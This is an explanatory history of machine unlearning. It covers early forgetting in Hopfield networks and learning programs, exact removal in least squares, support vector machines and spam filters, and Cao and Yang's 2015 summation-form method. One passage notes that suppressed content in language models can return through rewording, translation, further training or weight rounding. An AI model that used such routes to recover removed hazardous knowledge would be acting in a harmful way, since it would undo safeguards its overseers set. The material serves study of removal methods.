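# The history of machine unlearning, from early forgetting systems to erasure rights and hazardous knowledge

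## What it means for a trained model to forget

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned from certain data, without training a new one from scratch. The computer scientists Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang named the field in 2015, although researchers had been building forgetting into learning programs since the 1980s. Most early work under the new name dealt with privacy, as when a person asks a company to delete her records after it has trained a model on them. The term has since expanded to include attempts to remove copyrighted novels, or knowledge useful for making weapons, from language models, the systems behind chatbots.

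A network that learns a new task often gets worse at an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *"Forgetting" in Machine Learning and Beyond* (Sha, Nunes and Haller, 2024) distinguishes this accidental loss from selective forgetting, which is intentional. Machine unlearning is a form of selective forgetting in which someone chooses what to remove and the model should keep its other abilities.

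### Why deleting the row leaves its effect behind

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means searching for parameter values that make the function's outputs fit a collection of examples, the training set. For example, a hospital might fit a model to 10,000 patient records so that it predicts from a new patient's symptoms which treatment will work. Once training ends, the model no longer uses the training records, so its predictions would stay the same even if the hospital deleted all of them. When a patient asks for deletion and the hospital removes her row from the database, the parameters that her row helped to set don't change.

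Removing a record from some models is easy. Suppose 1,000 numbers have an average of exactly 50, and one of them is 1,049. Subtracting it from the total and dividing by the new count gives (1,000 × 50 − 1,049) / 999 = 49. This is exactly the average of the other 999 numbers, calculated without looking at them. This works because the average depends on the data only through a total and a count, and each number contributes to the total independently of the rest. Cao and Yang's 2015 method extended the idea to more useful learning algorithms by rewriting them in what they called summation form. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes deletion in this form as updating a small number of sums.

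A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, has no such total to subtract from. Its parameters, or weights, start at random values. The training program draws a few examples, measures the error in the network's outputs, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Then it draws more examples and computes the next shift from the updated weights.

A model with a single weight illustrates this problem. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and moves, at each step, halfway towards the next number in the data. After training on 10, 20 and 30, it has moved to 5, then 12.5, then 21.25. The 10 moved the weight by 5, so one might try to remove its effect by subtracting 5 from the final weight, which gives 16.25. But training on 20 and 30 alone gives 20. The subtraction removes too much because the 10 also changed the starting point of both later steps and made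 them shorter. In this model, one can still calculate the right correction, because the effect of the 10 halves with each later step and is 1.25 by the end. In a network with millions of weights, where every change depends on all the weights at once, no comparably simple formula exists.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, identify chance as a further obstacle. Training programs draw examples in random order, and parallel processors finish in an unpredictable sequence, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. A network therefore has no single correct set of weights after a deletion. A developer who saved a copy just before the record entered training can go back to it, but that copy lacks everything the network learned afterwards.

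### Retraining from scratch as the standard

A deletion request divides the training data into the forget set, the data to remove, and the retain set, the rest. The sure way to remove the forget set's influence is to retrain from scratch, which means training a new model on the retain set alone, by the same procedure as before. The forget set is not used in this training, so it cannot influence the new model's weights.

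Training involves chance, so retraining repeatedly on the same data produces somewhat different models. Unlearning is exact if it yields the same distribution of models as retraining without the deleted data, so that any given model is equally likely to result from either. Inspecting one finished model cannot establish this because, as Bourtoule and colleagues point out, models trained on the same data can differ and models trained on different data can be identical. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that agreement on a finite set of prompts does not establish exactness either, since exactness concerns the whole distribution.

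Approximate unlearning asks only that the two spreads be close. The usual way to say how close comes from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much any one person's data can change an algorithm's output. For every set *S* of possible models, an (ε, δ) guarantee requires

Pr[unlearned model in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in *S*] + δ,

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. With both at zero the definition becomes exact unlearning again, as *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2025) observes. Approximate methods that come with a proved bound of this sort go by the name of certified removal.

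Bourtoule and colleagues argue that training a model with differential privacy does not remove the need for unlearning. Differential privacy keeps each record's contribution small, but the model could not learn anything if every record contributed nothing. A person who withdraws her data is asking for its contribution to be removed entirely.

Retraining throws away all the computation that went into the old model, and it may have to be repeated because thousands of people may ask for deletion at different times. It also requires the developer to keep the full dataset, which *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) names as its main drawback. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, say that owners of deployed models often no longer have complete access to the original data. They also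 describe a loop that is hard to escape, in which researchers usually test a method meant to avoid the computation of retraining by comparing its result with a retrained model.

Bourtoule and colleagues say retraining gives the data owner a kind of certificate that her data is gone. Alkhatib and colleagues also object that such certificates can be forged, citing later work on the problem. A model owner can present a training history that omits the deleted record yet arrives at the same weights as training that included it. This matters if the model owner is dishonest, but it doesn't undermine retraining as a definition of what an honest owner should aim for.

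### Testing for traces from outside

A person who has asked for deletion can at best query the finished model, without seeing its training history or the range of models that training could have produced. Membership inference is a test that uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a particular record was in its training set. It can work because models tend to be more confident on examples they trained on than on new ones.

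In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues turned that tendency into a general attack. They trained "shadow" models to imitate the target, using data they controlled so they knew which records each model had trained on. They then used the shadow models' outputs to train another model to distinguish records that were in a training set from those that weren't, and applied it to the target. Against models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack reached median accuracies of 94% and 74%. Membership alone can be sensitive. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was in the training set would reveal that they had the disease.

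Researchers soon put the attack to work as a check on unlearning, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, recount: if the test still flags the forget set as training data, the deletion failed. The trouble is with the opposite result. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest known attacks on language models of up to a billion parameters. In practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. (AUC is the chance that a test ranks a random member above a random outsider, so 0.5 is guessing.)

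Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much of a trace documents leave in a trained model. They re-ran a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. They compared the result with the institute's released model, which was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the substitutions. Among documents new to the model, a single exposure raised the average log-probability per token by 0.0221, which makes each word or word fragment about 2% likelier. The effect is real but varies widely between documents. Even with the institute's model for comparison, which an outsider would not ordinarily have, the main test identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents when set to wrongly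 flag 1% of the others. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of source raised this to 31.4%.

If a membership test finds no sign of a single document after an unlearning procedure, that is weak evidence of removal, because the test would probably have found no sign of it beforehand either. Training on a group of documents is easier to detect, and thirteen matched pairs were enough to detect it with 80% probability. Repetition also makes detection easier, and the test began to detect most individual papers somewhere between four and eight exposures.

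### Records, knowledge and outputs

In the same experiment, scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted also became more likely, by 0.0421 per token, apparently because related papers had been inserted. This was more than the 0.0232 a paper gained from its own insertion. Much of what a model can do with a document comes from other documents, and those remain in the training data when the model is retrained without that document.

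Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, illustrate this with a model that classifies shapes. The forget set holds two circles and a star. After perfect retraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly because the retain set has many other circles, but it gets the star wrong because few stars remain. Removing the influence of records removes only what the model would not have learned without them, so a correctly unlearned model may answer questions about those records as well as before. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, give a more troubling example, in which a model retrained without one person's data may still infer her health status from the records of similar people once a user supplies a few public facts about her.

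Anyone unhappy with that outcome probably wants knowledge removal, which targets a fact, a topic or a capability, regardless of which records the model learned it from. Triantafillou and colleagues define the ideal as a model trained without any example of the target, even though the person asking may be able to supply only a few examples. It is hard to decide how much to remove. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that has lost "Paris is the capital of France" should also fail to place the Eiffel Tower in the capital. Bogen and colleagues raise a similar problem, in which a developer who deletes every copyrighted image of Spiderman still has to decide what to do about photographs of people in Halloween costumes. For many facts, nobody knows which records the model learned them from, so nobody can specify a forget set or retrain a model without it for comparison.

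Output suppression aims only to stop a system from producing certain content, whatever its weights may hold. Developers train the model to refuse, or place a filter between the model and the user. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so the information stays somewhere in the system. Content that developers suppress by adjusting the model itself often comes back. Yoon and colleagues collect cases where rewording a question, asking it in another language or training the model a little further recovered supposedly forgotten material. In one case, rounding the weights to save memory brought the material back.

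Researchers agree more on these divisions than on what to call them. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for removing records, judged by comparison with retraining without those records. In the same year, Triantafillou and colleagues call that "untraining" and use "unlearning" for removing whole concepts. In common use, "unlearning" still covers all of these, including suppression, so readers have to check what each paper set out to remove.

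Researchers disagree about which goal deserves the effort. Alkhatib and colleagues compare a model that never trained on your data but may still reveal private facts about you with one that did train on it but carries a statistical guarantee against revealing them, and they prefer the second. That seems right for someone who fears exposure, but the guarantee does less for someone who objects to the use itself. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on mathematical reasoning examples without permission and then has to remove them. If the developer blocked only the original questions, the model would pass many published tests of unlearning but would still be better at mathematics because of those examples.

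### Three questions through the history

Researchers in the 1980s hoped that forgetting would make models learn better. Later researchers had the European right to erasure in mind, and Wang and colleagues also cite the need to remove outdated data and records planted by an attacker. The motive tends to determine what counts as forgetting, since privacy requests concern particular records, unlike worries about weapons.

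Researchers also compare the speed of unlearning methods with that of retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues reported that their method handled deletions 4.63 times faster than retraining on a dataset of shopping records, but only 1.36 times faster on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A method that saves computation may still need extra storage or leave the model less accurate.

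## Forgetting as a way to improve or test a learner, 1983 to 2014

Researchers used the word "unlearning" for a deliberate change to a trained network 32 years before Cao and Yang named the field. The early researchers had goals unrelated to privacy. Some wanted memories that were easier to recall, programs that solved problems faster, or classifiers that stayed accurate as the world changed. Others wanted to predict, with little computation, how a classifier would do on new data, and their search led to methods that remove an example exactly, with the same result as retraining without it.

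### Reverse learning in a memory network

In *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983) studied a network that recalls a whole stored pattern from part of it. Each artificial neuron is in one of two states, +1 or −1, so a memory is a list of plus and minus signs. Every pair of neurons i and j has a connection strength Tᵢⱼ. To recall a memory, the network starts from some arrangement of signs and updates one neuron at a time. It multiplies the state of every other neuron by the strength of its connection to that neuron, adds up the results, and sets the neuron to the sign of the total. The updates continue until no neuron changes. If the starting arrangement resembles one stored memory and not the others, the network settles on that memory.

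Storing a memory μ changes each connection by

ΔTᵢⱼ = μᵢμⱼ,

which adds 1 where the two neurons have the same sign in the memory and subtracts 1 where their signs differ. The unlearning rule reverses the sign and multiplies by a small number ε:

ΔTᵢⱼ = −εμᵢμⱼ.

Hopfield and colleagues wanted to fix two faults in their network. Some memories were much easier to reach than others, a fault they nicknamed the "50% of all stimuli remind me of sex" problem. The network also recalled things that nobody had stored. In their example, a network that has learned "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey" may recall "Walter, grey", because grey resembles black and white equally.

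Their remedy was to start the network from a random arrangement, let it settle, weakly unlearn whatever it had settled on, and repeat. They tried this on 32 neurons holding five memories, with ε set to 0.01. They measured a memory's accessibility as the fraction of random starts that led to it. At first, the most accessible memory was reached from about three times as many starts as the least accessible one. Unlearning reduced this ratio to 1.4, and fewer starts ended in spurious memories.

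This happens because each arrangement has an energy, and the network always moves downhill until it reaches the bottom of a valley. Deep valleys tend to be wide, so the most random starts end in them. They therefore receive the most unlearning, which makes them shallower. Hopfield and colleagues also tried clipping the connection strengths and adding a threshold, but neither helped in the same way. They thought this was because neither change responds to how easily the network reaches each state. Too much unlearning destroyed the real memories as well.

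Chance determined what this procedure weakened, and nobody was trying to remove a particular memory. The learning rule would have made that possible, because each connection strength is a sum with one term per stored memory. Applying the unlearning rule to one of those memories with ε = 1 would subtract its term and leave exactly the strengths the network would have had without it. Any spurious memory that depended on it would also disappear. Hopfield and colleagues did not need this because they wanted to keep all five stored memories.

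Around the same time, the biologists Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison independently proposed that brains do something similar during REM sleep, the stage in which most vivid dreams occur. They suggested that random signals from the brain stem set off unwanted patterns of activity in the cortex, and that the brain then weakens the connections that produced them. Hopfield and colleagues said that questions about the brain had not motivated their model, which they simulated with 32 two-state neurons. They claimed only that it showed the general idea could work mathematically, and the simulation is not evidence that sleeping brains do this.

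### Correct knowledge that slows a program down

Forgetting could also help programs that stored explicit facts. Markovitch and Scott (1988), in *The Role of Forgetting in Learning*, experimented with a program that learned to find a series of moves from a starting situation to a goal. Most of what it learned made it worse at the task, even though the knowledge was correct and came from solving similar problems. Deleting items at random sometimes improved its performance substantially.

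They defined the value of an item of knowledge as the average difference it makes to the time needed to solve a problem. Suppose a program has stored a shortcut that takes one second to check on every problem and saves 50 seconds on one problem in a hundred. The shortcut saves an average of half a second per problem but takes a full second to check, so the program is better off without it. The value also depends on what else the program knows. Two shortcuts that apply to the same problems may each be worth having alone, but the program gains nothing by checking both.

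This makes it hard to decide what to forget. Markovitch and Scott explained in *Information Filtering* (1993) that measuring an item's value accurately would require considering it together with every subset of the program's other knowledge. With only 20 other items, there are more than a million subsets. Practical systems relied on rough signs of usefulness, such as how often the program had used an item. Even random deletion can help when most items are harmful, because it will probably remove a harmful one.

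By 1993 Markovitch and Scott treated forgetting as one of five points at which a designer could filter out harmful knowledge. Their own system, Lassy, filtered at a different point. Lassy sped up programs in Prolog, a language based on logical proof, by saving results it had already proved. Trying these results on a subgoal that was going to fail anyway could make a search much longer, so Lassy kept them in memory but didn't use them on subgoals that would probably fail. A designer who only wants speed has no reason to care whether a program erases a fact or just stops using it.

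### Dropping old examples when the world changes

A correct rule can also become wrong after a program learns it, which researchers call concept drift. For instance, rules for predicting the weather change with the season, but a program given only temperature and cloud cover has no direct information about the season. Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, described FLORA, a family of programs that handle concept drift by using only a window of recent examples.

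A FLORA program keeps a set of descriptions such as "small and red", each with counters for the positive and negative examples in the window that match it. When a new example arrives, the program raises the counters of the descriptions that match it and, if necessary, loosens a description or adds a new one. When an example leaves the window, a separate function named "forget" lowers the matching counters and deletes any description whose count reaches zero. If the program had set aside a description because of a single counterexample, it uses that description again once the counterexample leaves the window.

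The FLORA2 version also adjusts the size of the window. It cuts the window by 20% if its recent accuracy is below 70% and falling, or if its descriptions have become too complicated for the number of examples they cover, since either may be a sign of drift. When its descriptions seem stable, it drops one old example for each new one, and when they seem extremely stable, it drops two. Otherwise it drops none and the window grows. Widmer and Kubat tested it on a sequence of three concepts, "small and red", then "green or circular", then "medium or large", switching after every 40 examples. Accuracy fell sharply at each switch but soon climbed back towards 100%.

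FLORA's forgetting served this purpose well, but it doesn't amount to deletion. Suppose the program is given a small red square and then a large red square, both positive examples. It may loosen its description from "small red square" to "red square" to cover both. When the small square leaves the window, the looser description stays because it still matches the large one. A program trained on the large square alone would have stored "large red square". FLORA has no operation for tightening a description, so the forgotten square still affects what the program has learned.

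FLORA3 saved its descriptions during stable periods and checked them when it detected a possible change, in case an earlier context had returned. When Widmer and Kubat ran the three concepts in the same order three times, FLORA3 usually recovered faster than FLORA2 from the first repetition onwards. Because the saved descriptions came from examples that the program had supposedly forgotten, this method would be unsuitable for data that someone wanted removed.

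Catastrophic forgetting, the accidental loss described earlier, is a harmful form of the same trade-off. If the single-weight model from the introduction trains on a long run of 10s and then on a run of 20s, it ends up close to 20 and no longer fits the first task. FLORA2 drops old examples when there is some evidence that they mislead, whereas this model loses the 10s whether or not it will need them again. Sha and colleagues list the loss of information that would have helped with future tasks as one of the harms. The effect can't be used to delete a record reliably either, because an old number's influence on this model never quite reaches zero, and nobody controls what a large network forgets.

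### Removing one observation from a fitted line

Statistics offered something more precise. Least squares fits a line to scattered points by making the sum of the squared vertical misses as small as possible. Write an observation as a list of inputs x and an outcome y, and let w be the fitted weights, so that the prediction is x·w. The weights are

w = A⁻¹b,

where A is the sum of xxᵀ over all observations (xxᵀ is the table of products of the inputs with one another) and b is the sum of xy. Both are sums with one term per observation, like the average in the introduction, so deleting an observation means subtracting its terms. The remaining difficulty is that the formula uses the inverse of A, which is expensive to compute afresh. Because xxᵀ comes from a single list of inputs, mathematicians call it a rank-one matrix, and a standard identity gives the effect of subtracting such a matrix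 on the inverse. The new weights are

w − A⁻¹x · e / (1 − h).

Here e = y − x·w is the amount by which the old line missed the observation. The observation's leverage, h = xᵀA⁻¹x, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the observation pulls the line towards itself.

The line that best fits the three points (−1, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 6) is y = 3 + 2.5x. Suppose we want to delete (1, 6).

1. The line predicts 5.5 at that point, so e = 0.5.
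2. The inputs are (1, 1), where the first 1 stands for the intercept and the second for the position. A has 3 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so A⁻¹x = (1/3, 1/2) and h = 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6.
3. Dividing e by 1 − h gives 0.5 / (1/6) = 3, and the correction is 3 × (1/3, 1/2) = (1, 1.5).
4. Subtracting it from (3, 2.5) leaves (2, 1), which is the line y = 2 + x.

This line passes through both remaining points, so a fresh fit would give the same line. The calculation used the old line, the stored inverse and the deleted point, without revisiting the other two. With p weights, it takes roughly p² multiplications, regardless of the number of observations. The formula fails only if h is 1, which happens when the remaining data can no longer determine the weights, such as after deleting one of the last two points. Later work on certified removal applied the same kind of correction to other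 models, where it is only approximate.

The 3 in the third step is also the error that a line fitted without the deleted point would have made on it, because the new line predicts 3 there and the true value is 6. A statistician can therefore test, without fitting a second line, how well the method predicts each point from all the others. This test, called leave-one-out, brought the word "unlearning" into the literature on classifiers.

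### Unlearning in support vector machines

In 2000 Cauwenberghs and Poggio, in *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*, extended exact removal to the support vector machine, a popular classifier of the time. This machine places a boundary between two classes of examples and tries to keep a clear strip on either side of it. It labels the classes +1 and −1 and computes a score

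f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b,

whose sign is the predicted class. The sum runs over the training examples. K measures how similar two examples are, b is a constant, and αᵢ is a coefficient between 0 and a cap C that the user chooses. The product yᵢf(xᵢ) is positive when example i lies on the correct side of the boundary, and training sorts the examples by its value:

- Margin points have a product of exactly 1, so they lie on the edge of the strip. Their coefficients can take any value from 0 to C.
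- Error points have a product below 1. They lie inside the strip or on the wrong side of the boundary, and their coefficients equal C.
- Ignored points have a product above 1 and a coefficient of 0. They contribute nothing to the score.

Deleting an ignored point therefore requires no change to the machine. Suppose the examples lie on a line, with negative ones at −4 and −1 and positive ones at 1 and 5, and that C is high enough for the machine to separate them completely. The boundary falls at 0, halfway between the margin points −1 and 1. Deleting the example at 5 leaves the boundary at 0. If we delete the one at 1 instead, the example at 5 becomes a margin point and the boundary moves to 2, halfway between −1 and 5.

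To delete a margin or error point, the algorithm lowers its coefficient towards 0. As it does so, the coefficients of the margin points and the constant b have to shift as well, so that every margin point stays on the edge of the strip. An inverse matrix that the program keeps from training gives the size of each shift. The program lowers the coefficient as far as it can before some other point changes group. A margin point may run out of coefficient and become an ignored point, for example, or an ignored point may drift onto the edge of the strip. The program then updates the groups and the matrix and carries on. When margin point k leaves its group, the entries R of the inverse matrix change by

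Rᵢⱼ ← Rᵢⱼ − RᵢₖRₖⱼ / Rₖₖ,

so the program never has to invert a matrix from scratch. Once the deleted point's coefficient is 0, it has no part in the score, and all the remaining points satisfy the conditions for the best solution. The result is the machine that training without the point would have produced. The training method of Cauwenberghs and Poggio adds examples one at a time by the same steps in the opposite direction, and they called the reversal "decremental unlearning".

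Cauwenberghs and Poggio wanted to use unlearning for leave-one-out testing. Running this test on 1,000 examples ordinarily means training 1,000 machines, each without one example, and counting how many misclassify the example left out of their training. They needed only two passes through the data, one to train the machine and one to unlearn each example in turn, and the second took about as long as the first. In the example above, the machine trained without the point at 1 places it on the negative side, so the test records an error.

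The published algorithm stops as soon as the test result is determined. If the machine already misclassifies an example, removing it can only increase the error, so the algorithm records a misclassification and removes nothing. For other examples, it stops when the example crosses the boundary, even if the example's coefficient is still well above 0. Each new test starts from the full model. A company honouring a deletion request could use the same steps, but it would have to reduce the coefficient to 0 every time and keep the resulting model.

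Cauwenberghs and Poggio also explained why a method that needed less computation often worked. Manfred Opper and Ole Winther had estimated leave-one-out errors from a linear approximation, which amounts to taking the algorithm's first step and extrapolating from it. The estimate was satisfactory in most cases but not all, because it missed what happens after points change group. Researchers who later worked on approximate unlearning often faced the same choice between making one quick correction and tracking the model through every change.

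### Retiring old data, 2001 to 2014

Other researchers wanted to remove data permanently, usually because it was out of date. Fung and Mangasarian (2001), in *Incremental Support Vector Machine Classification*, described a simpler linear classifier that could add new data and remove old data. It compressed a block of perhaps millions of examples, each described by n numbers, into one small matrix with n + 1 rows and columns. Tveit, Hetland and Engum (2003), in *Incremental and Decremental Proximal Support Vector Classification using Decay Coefficients*, gave data less weight as it aged. Decay is useful when patterns in the data change over time, but it doesn't remove old examples completely. If a program multiplied an example's weight by 0.9 in every round, about 0.5% of the weight would remain after 50 rounds.

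Duan, Li and colleagues (2007), in *Decremental Learning Algorithms for Nonlinear Langrangian and Least Squares Support Vector Machines*, updated a stored inverse matrix when one or more examples were removed from the training set. For a single example, they used the same contraction as Cauwenberghs and Poggio. In their table, removing one example from a set of 2,020 took 282.5 units of processor time with the update and 289.3 with a fresh inversion, a saving of 2.4%, although they concluded that the update cut the running time "heavily". They left open how to choose the examples to discard. In their setting this was a technical question about keeping the training set small, since nobody outside was making the choice for them.

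Cauwenberghs and Poggio's method removes one record at a time, so removing a month of old records means running it once for each. Karasuyama and Takeuchi's *Multiple Incremental Decremental Learning of Support Vector Machines* (2009) lowers all the unwanted coefficients to 0 together. The method takes the most computation when a point changes group, and a direct route to the new solution involves fewer of these changes than adjusting one coefficient at a time. Under simplifying assumptions, the number of changes for m points falls by a factor of √m, so 49 points would need a seventh of the work. Karasuyama and Takeuchi tested the method on predicting whether a river's flow would rise or fall, starting from 1,423 daily observations and then replacing the oldest 30 with 30 new ones. It was faster than both repeated single updates and a leading program for training from scratch, especially when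 the cap C was large.

The maintainers of that program, LIBSVM, had tried for years to add such a feature because many users asked for it. Tsai, Lin and Lin explained why they had failed in the 2014 paper *Incremental and Decremental Training for Linear Classification*. Removing an example takes a row and a column out of a large table of similarities, which complicates the program, and the existing techniques might not save much time. They settled for linear classifiers and a simpler method called a warm start, which keeps the old weights and resumes training from them on the remaining data. If few examples are removed, the new best weights should be close to the old ones and training should finish quickly. They warned that such methods are not guaranteed to be faster than retraining from scratch.

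A warm start needs the whole retain set, unlike the rank-one formula. It also depends on the problem having a single best solution, as it does for these linear classifiers. Training that runs to the end will reach the same weights wherever it starts. In practice every program stops slightly early, so a model that started from the old weights may stay slightly closer to them. Some training methods store a coefficient for every example, and a program handling a deletion request can reuse those coefficients only if it knows exactly which examples have gone. Tsai and colleagues noted that this information may not be available in practice, and they preferred methods that store only the weights.

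Each of these techniques fits one family of models, which is why Cao and Yang could later present their own approach as more general.

### Forget commands in spam filters

By the early 2000s ordinary computer users could make a spam filter forget messages it had learned from. Users trained these filters by marking messages as spam or as legitimate mail. An early version of the open-source filter SpamAssassin had a separate command for forgetting, *sa-forget*. By August 2003 the command had become an option of the main training tool, as Vibber (2003) described in a mailing-list post, *spamassassin setup. (slightly OT)*. Vibber added that users who relabelled a message didn't need the option, because the filter automatically unlearned the old label first. The manual for the training tool, *sa-learn*, still lists the option.

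The rival filter SpamBayes had the same ability. After training it on the wrong mailbox, Montanaro wrote a few lines of code to reverse the mistake (Montanaro, 2002, *Is this the right way to untrain a group of messages?*). Two months later a user asked whether the program could "subtract" a message, expecting at best an approximation. The developer Tim Peters replied that the mathematics was exactly reversible and that the classifier already had an "unlearn" function (Nygard, 2003, *Un-classify an email message*).

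It was reversible because such a filter works from counts. If the word "mortgage" has appeared in 40 of 200 spam messages, unlearning one of those messages changes the counts to 39 of 199, the same as if the filter had never seen it. The filter could therefore delete a message's influence exactly, and it was in daily use more than a decade before the field had a name.

Untraining a message required its original text to identify which counts to lower, but the filter kept its counts and discarded the messages. Meyer explained in *Query* that SpamBayes held messages for seven days by default, after which a user basically could not untrain them. The version for Microsoft's Outlook offered untraining only as part of relabelling, as Meyer noted in *Odd behavior with messages* (2005). A user who had trained the filter on a message that belonged in neither category therefore could not undo the training.

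The users who ran these commands were correcting their own filters, and the people who had sent the messages had no say. Neither did the people whose data a researcher used, when the researcher dropped old examples. There was also no general standard for when forgetting was complete. Least squares and support vector machines happened to have one, because each data set has a best fit to compare with, while Hopfield's network and the FLORA programs only had to perform better afterwards. In a spam filter, a message could affect more than the word counts. SpamAssassin had an option to add addresses to a separate list of approved senders as it learned, so removing every effect of a message could mean correcting that list too.

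## The 2015 paper that named machine unlearning

By 2015, spam-filter users could make a program forget a message, and statisticians could remove a point from a fitted line. In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), Cao and Yang proposed that any system holding people's data should be able to forget a chosen part of it and everything computed from that part. They presented the paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which gave it a Test of Time Award ten years later. According to Columbia University's *Four Professors Recognized with Test of Time Awards* (2025), the paper won for introducing the idea that models should forget specific training data on request without retraining. Some programs could already do this, but Cao and Yang offered one method for many kinds of learning.

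### Forgetting what a system has computed

Suppose a film website uses its users' ratings to calculate which films are similar, then uses those similarities to predict what each user will like. If a user deletes a rating, it still affects the similarities and the predictions. Cao and Yang called the original data, the calculations and their results together the data's lineage.

They imagined "forgetting systems" that would track this lineage and, on request, reverse the effects of a piece of data so that all later operations ran as if it had never existed. A user could ask such a system to forget something as small as a single search. If one company's system had passed the data to another's, the two systems would coordinate to remove it, and this coordination could extend across the whole web.

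Existing tools did only part of this. Google let users delete their search history but kept what it had derived from that history. Secure deletion prevented anyone from recovering a file from a disk but largely ignored what other programs had computed from the file. Tools for tracking the flow of information through a program usually followed direct copies of data but not statistics computed from it, since otherwise they would soon mark almost everything as affected. Cao and Yang chose to work on machine learning, which they considered one of the hardest parts of the problem, and left the rest for later.

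Cao and Yang gave three reasons for wanting systems to forget. The first was privacy. Other researchers had shown that a model for choosing doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, could reveal patients' genetic markers. The law was also changing, and by October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links under a "right to be forgotten" ruling by the European Union's highest court.

The second reason was security, because an attacker who slips false examples into the training data of a spam or malware detector can make it miss real threats. The third was usability. A member of their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for *Jeopardy!* on it. The lab member's phone then kept showing him news about the quiz show, even after he deleted the search.

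Cao and Yang presented these motives as equally important, but their experiments focused more on security. Three of the four systems they tested were detectors, and they devised a new attack on each.

### Completeness and timeliness

Cao and Yang proposed two measures of a forgetting system. Timeliness is how much faster forgetting is than retraining. Completeness is how closely the system after unlearning matches one retrained from scratch without the forgotten data. They measured completeness as the percentage of test inputs on which the two systems make the same prediction, whether or not it is correct.

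A high percentage means little when the forget set is small. If a developer must delete one record out of a million and does nothing, the untouched model will probably agree with a retrained one on almost every input. The measure is more informative when the forget set had a large effect on predictions, as it did in the paper's tests of polluted detectors.

Cao and Yang also argued that if the two systems agreed on every possible input, nobody could discover the deleted data, even by examining the model itself. Agreement doesn't guarantee this, because two systems can give the same outputs while storing different numbers. For example, a filter that labels messages as spam when they score above 0.5 gives the same label for scores of 0.7 and 0.9.

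### Learning from sums

Their method came from a theory about unreliable data. In *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1998), Kearns wanted to identify learning algorithms that could cope with wrongly labelled examples. He described what researchers call statistical query learning, in which an algorithm requests statistics about the data but may not look at any individual example. It might request the fraction of messages that are spam and contain the word "prize", and it would receive an estimate. If the data set is large, a few wrong labels have little effect on these estimates.

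Chu, Kim and colleagues, in *Map-Reduce for Machine Learning on Multicore* (2006), used the same restriction to divide work among a computer's processors. If an algorithm needs only sums over the data, each processor can add up its own share, and the program can combine the results. They rewrote ten common algorithms in this summation form without approximation. One was least squares, which uses the two sums A and b described earlier for removing a point from a fitted line.

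Cao and Yang realised that the summation form also makes deletion easy. Let xᵢ be a training example and lᵢ its label. The algorithm applies a fixed function gₖ to every example and adds up the results:

Gₖ = Σ gₖ(xᵢ, lᵢ).

It computes the model from a small number m of such sums, which the program saves:

model = Learn(G₁, G₂, …, Gₘ).

To forget example p, the program subtracts its term from each sum and runs the last step again:

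new model = Learn(G₁ − g₁(xₚ, lₚ), …, Gₘ − gₘ(xₚ, lₚ)).

Naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters, shows how this works. It estimates the probability that a message is spam from the words in it, treating the words as independent of one another. With a single word, the formula is

P(spam | word) = P(spam) × P(word | spam) / P(word).

Suppose a filter has trained on 1,000 messages, 300 of them spam. The word "prize" appears in 90 of the spam messages and 10 of the legitimate ones. A user wants the filter to forget one spam message that contains the word.

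| Stored count | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1,000 | 999 |
| Spam messages | 300 | 299 |
| Messages containing "prize" | 100 | 99 |
| Spam messages containing "prize" | 90 | 89 |

Before the deletion, the probability that a message containing "prize" is spam is (300/1,000) × (90/300) / (100/1,000) = 0.9. Afterwards it is (299/999) × (89/299) / (99/999) = 89/99, or about 0.899. A filter trained from scratch on the other 999 messages would have the same four counts and therefore give the same probability.

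In their version of this example, Cao and Yang reduced the total to N − 1 in the formula for P(word) but left it at N in the formula for P(spam), probably by mistake. P(spam) would then be 299/1,000 instead of the 299/999 that retraining gives. The error is tiny after one deletion but would grow with each further one.

The deletion is exact, however complicated the Learn step is, if that step uses only the sums. The functions must also be fixed before training, and someone must still have the example to calculate what to subtract. The sums must be exact too, whereas Kearns's algorithms had to use estimates.

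SpamBayes already subtracted messages from its counts, but Cao and Yang applied the idea to every stage of training, including the selection of features. Many detectors consider thousands of features and keep only the informative ones. Deleting an example can change which features those are.

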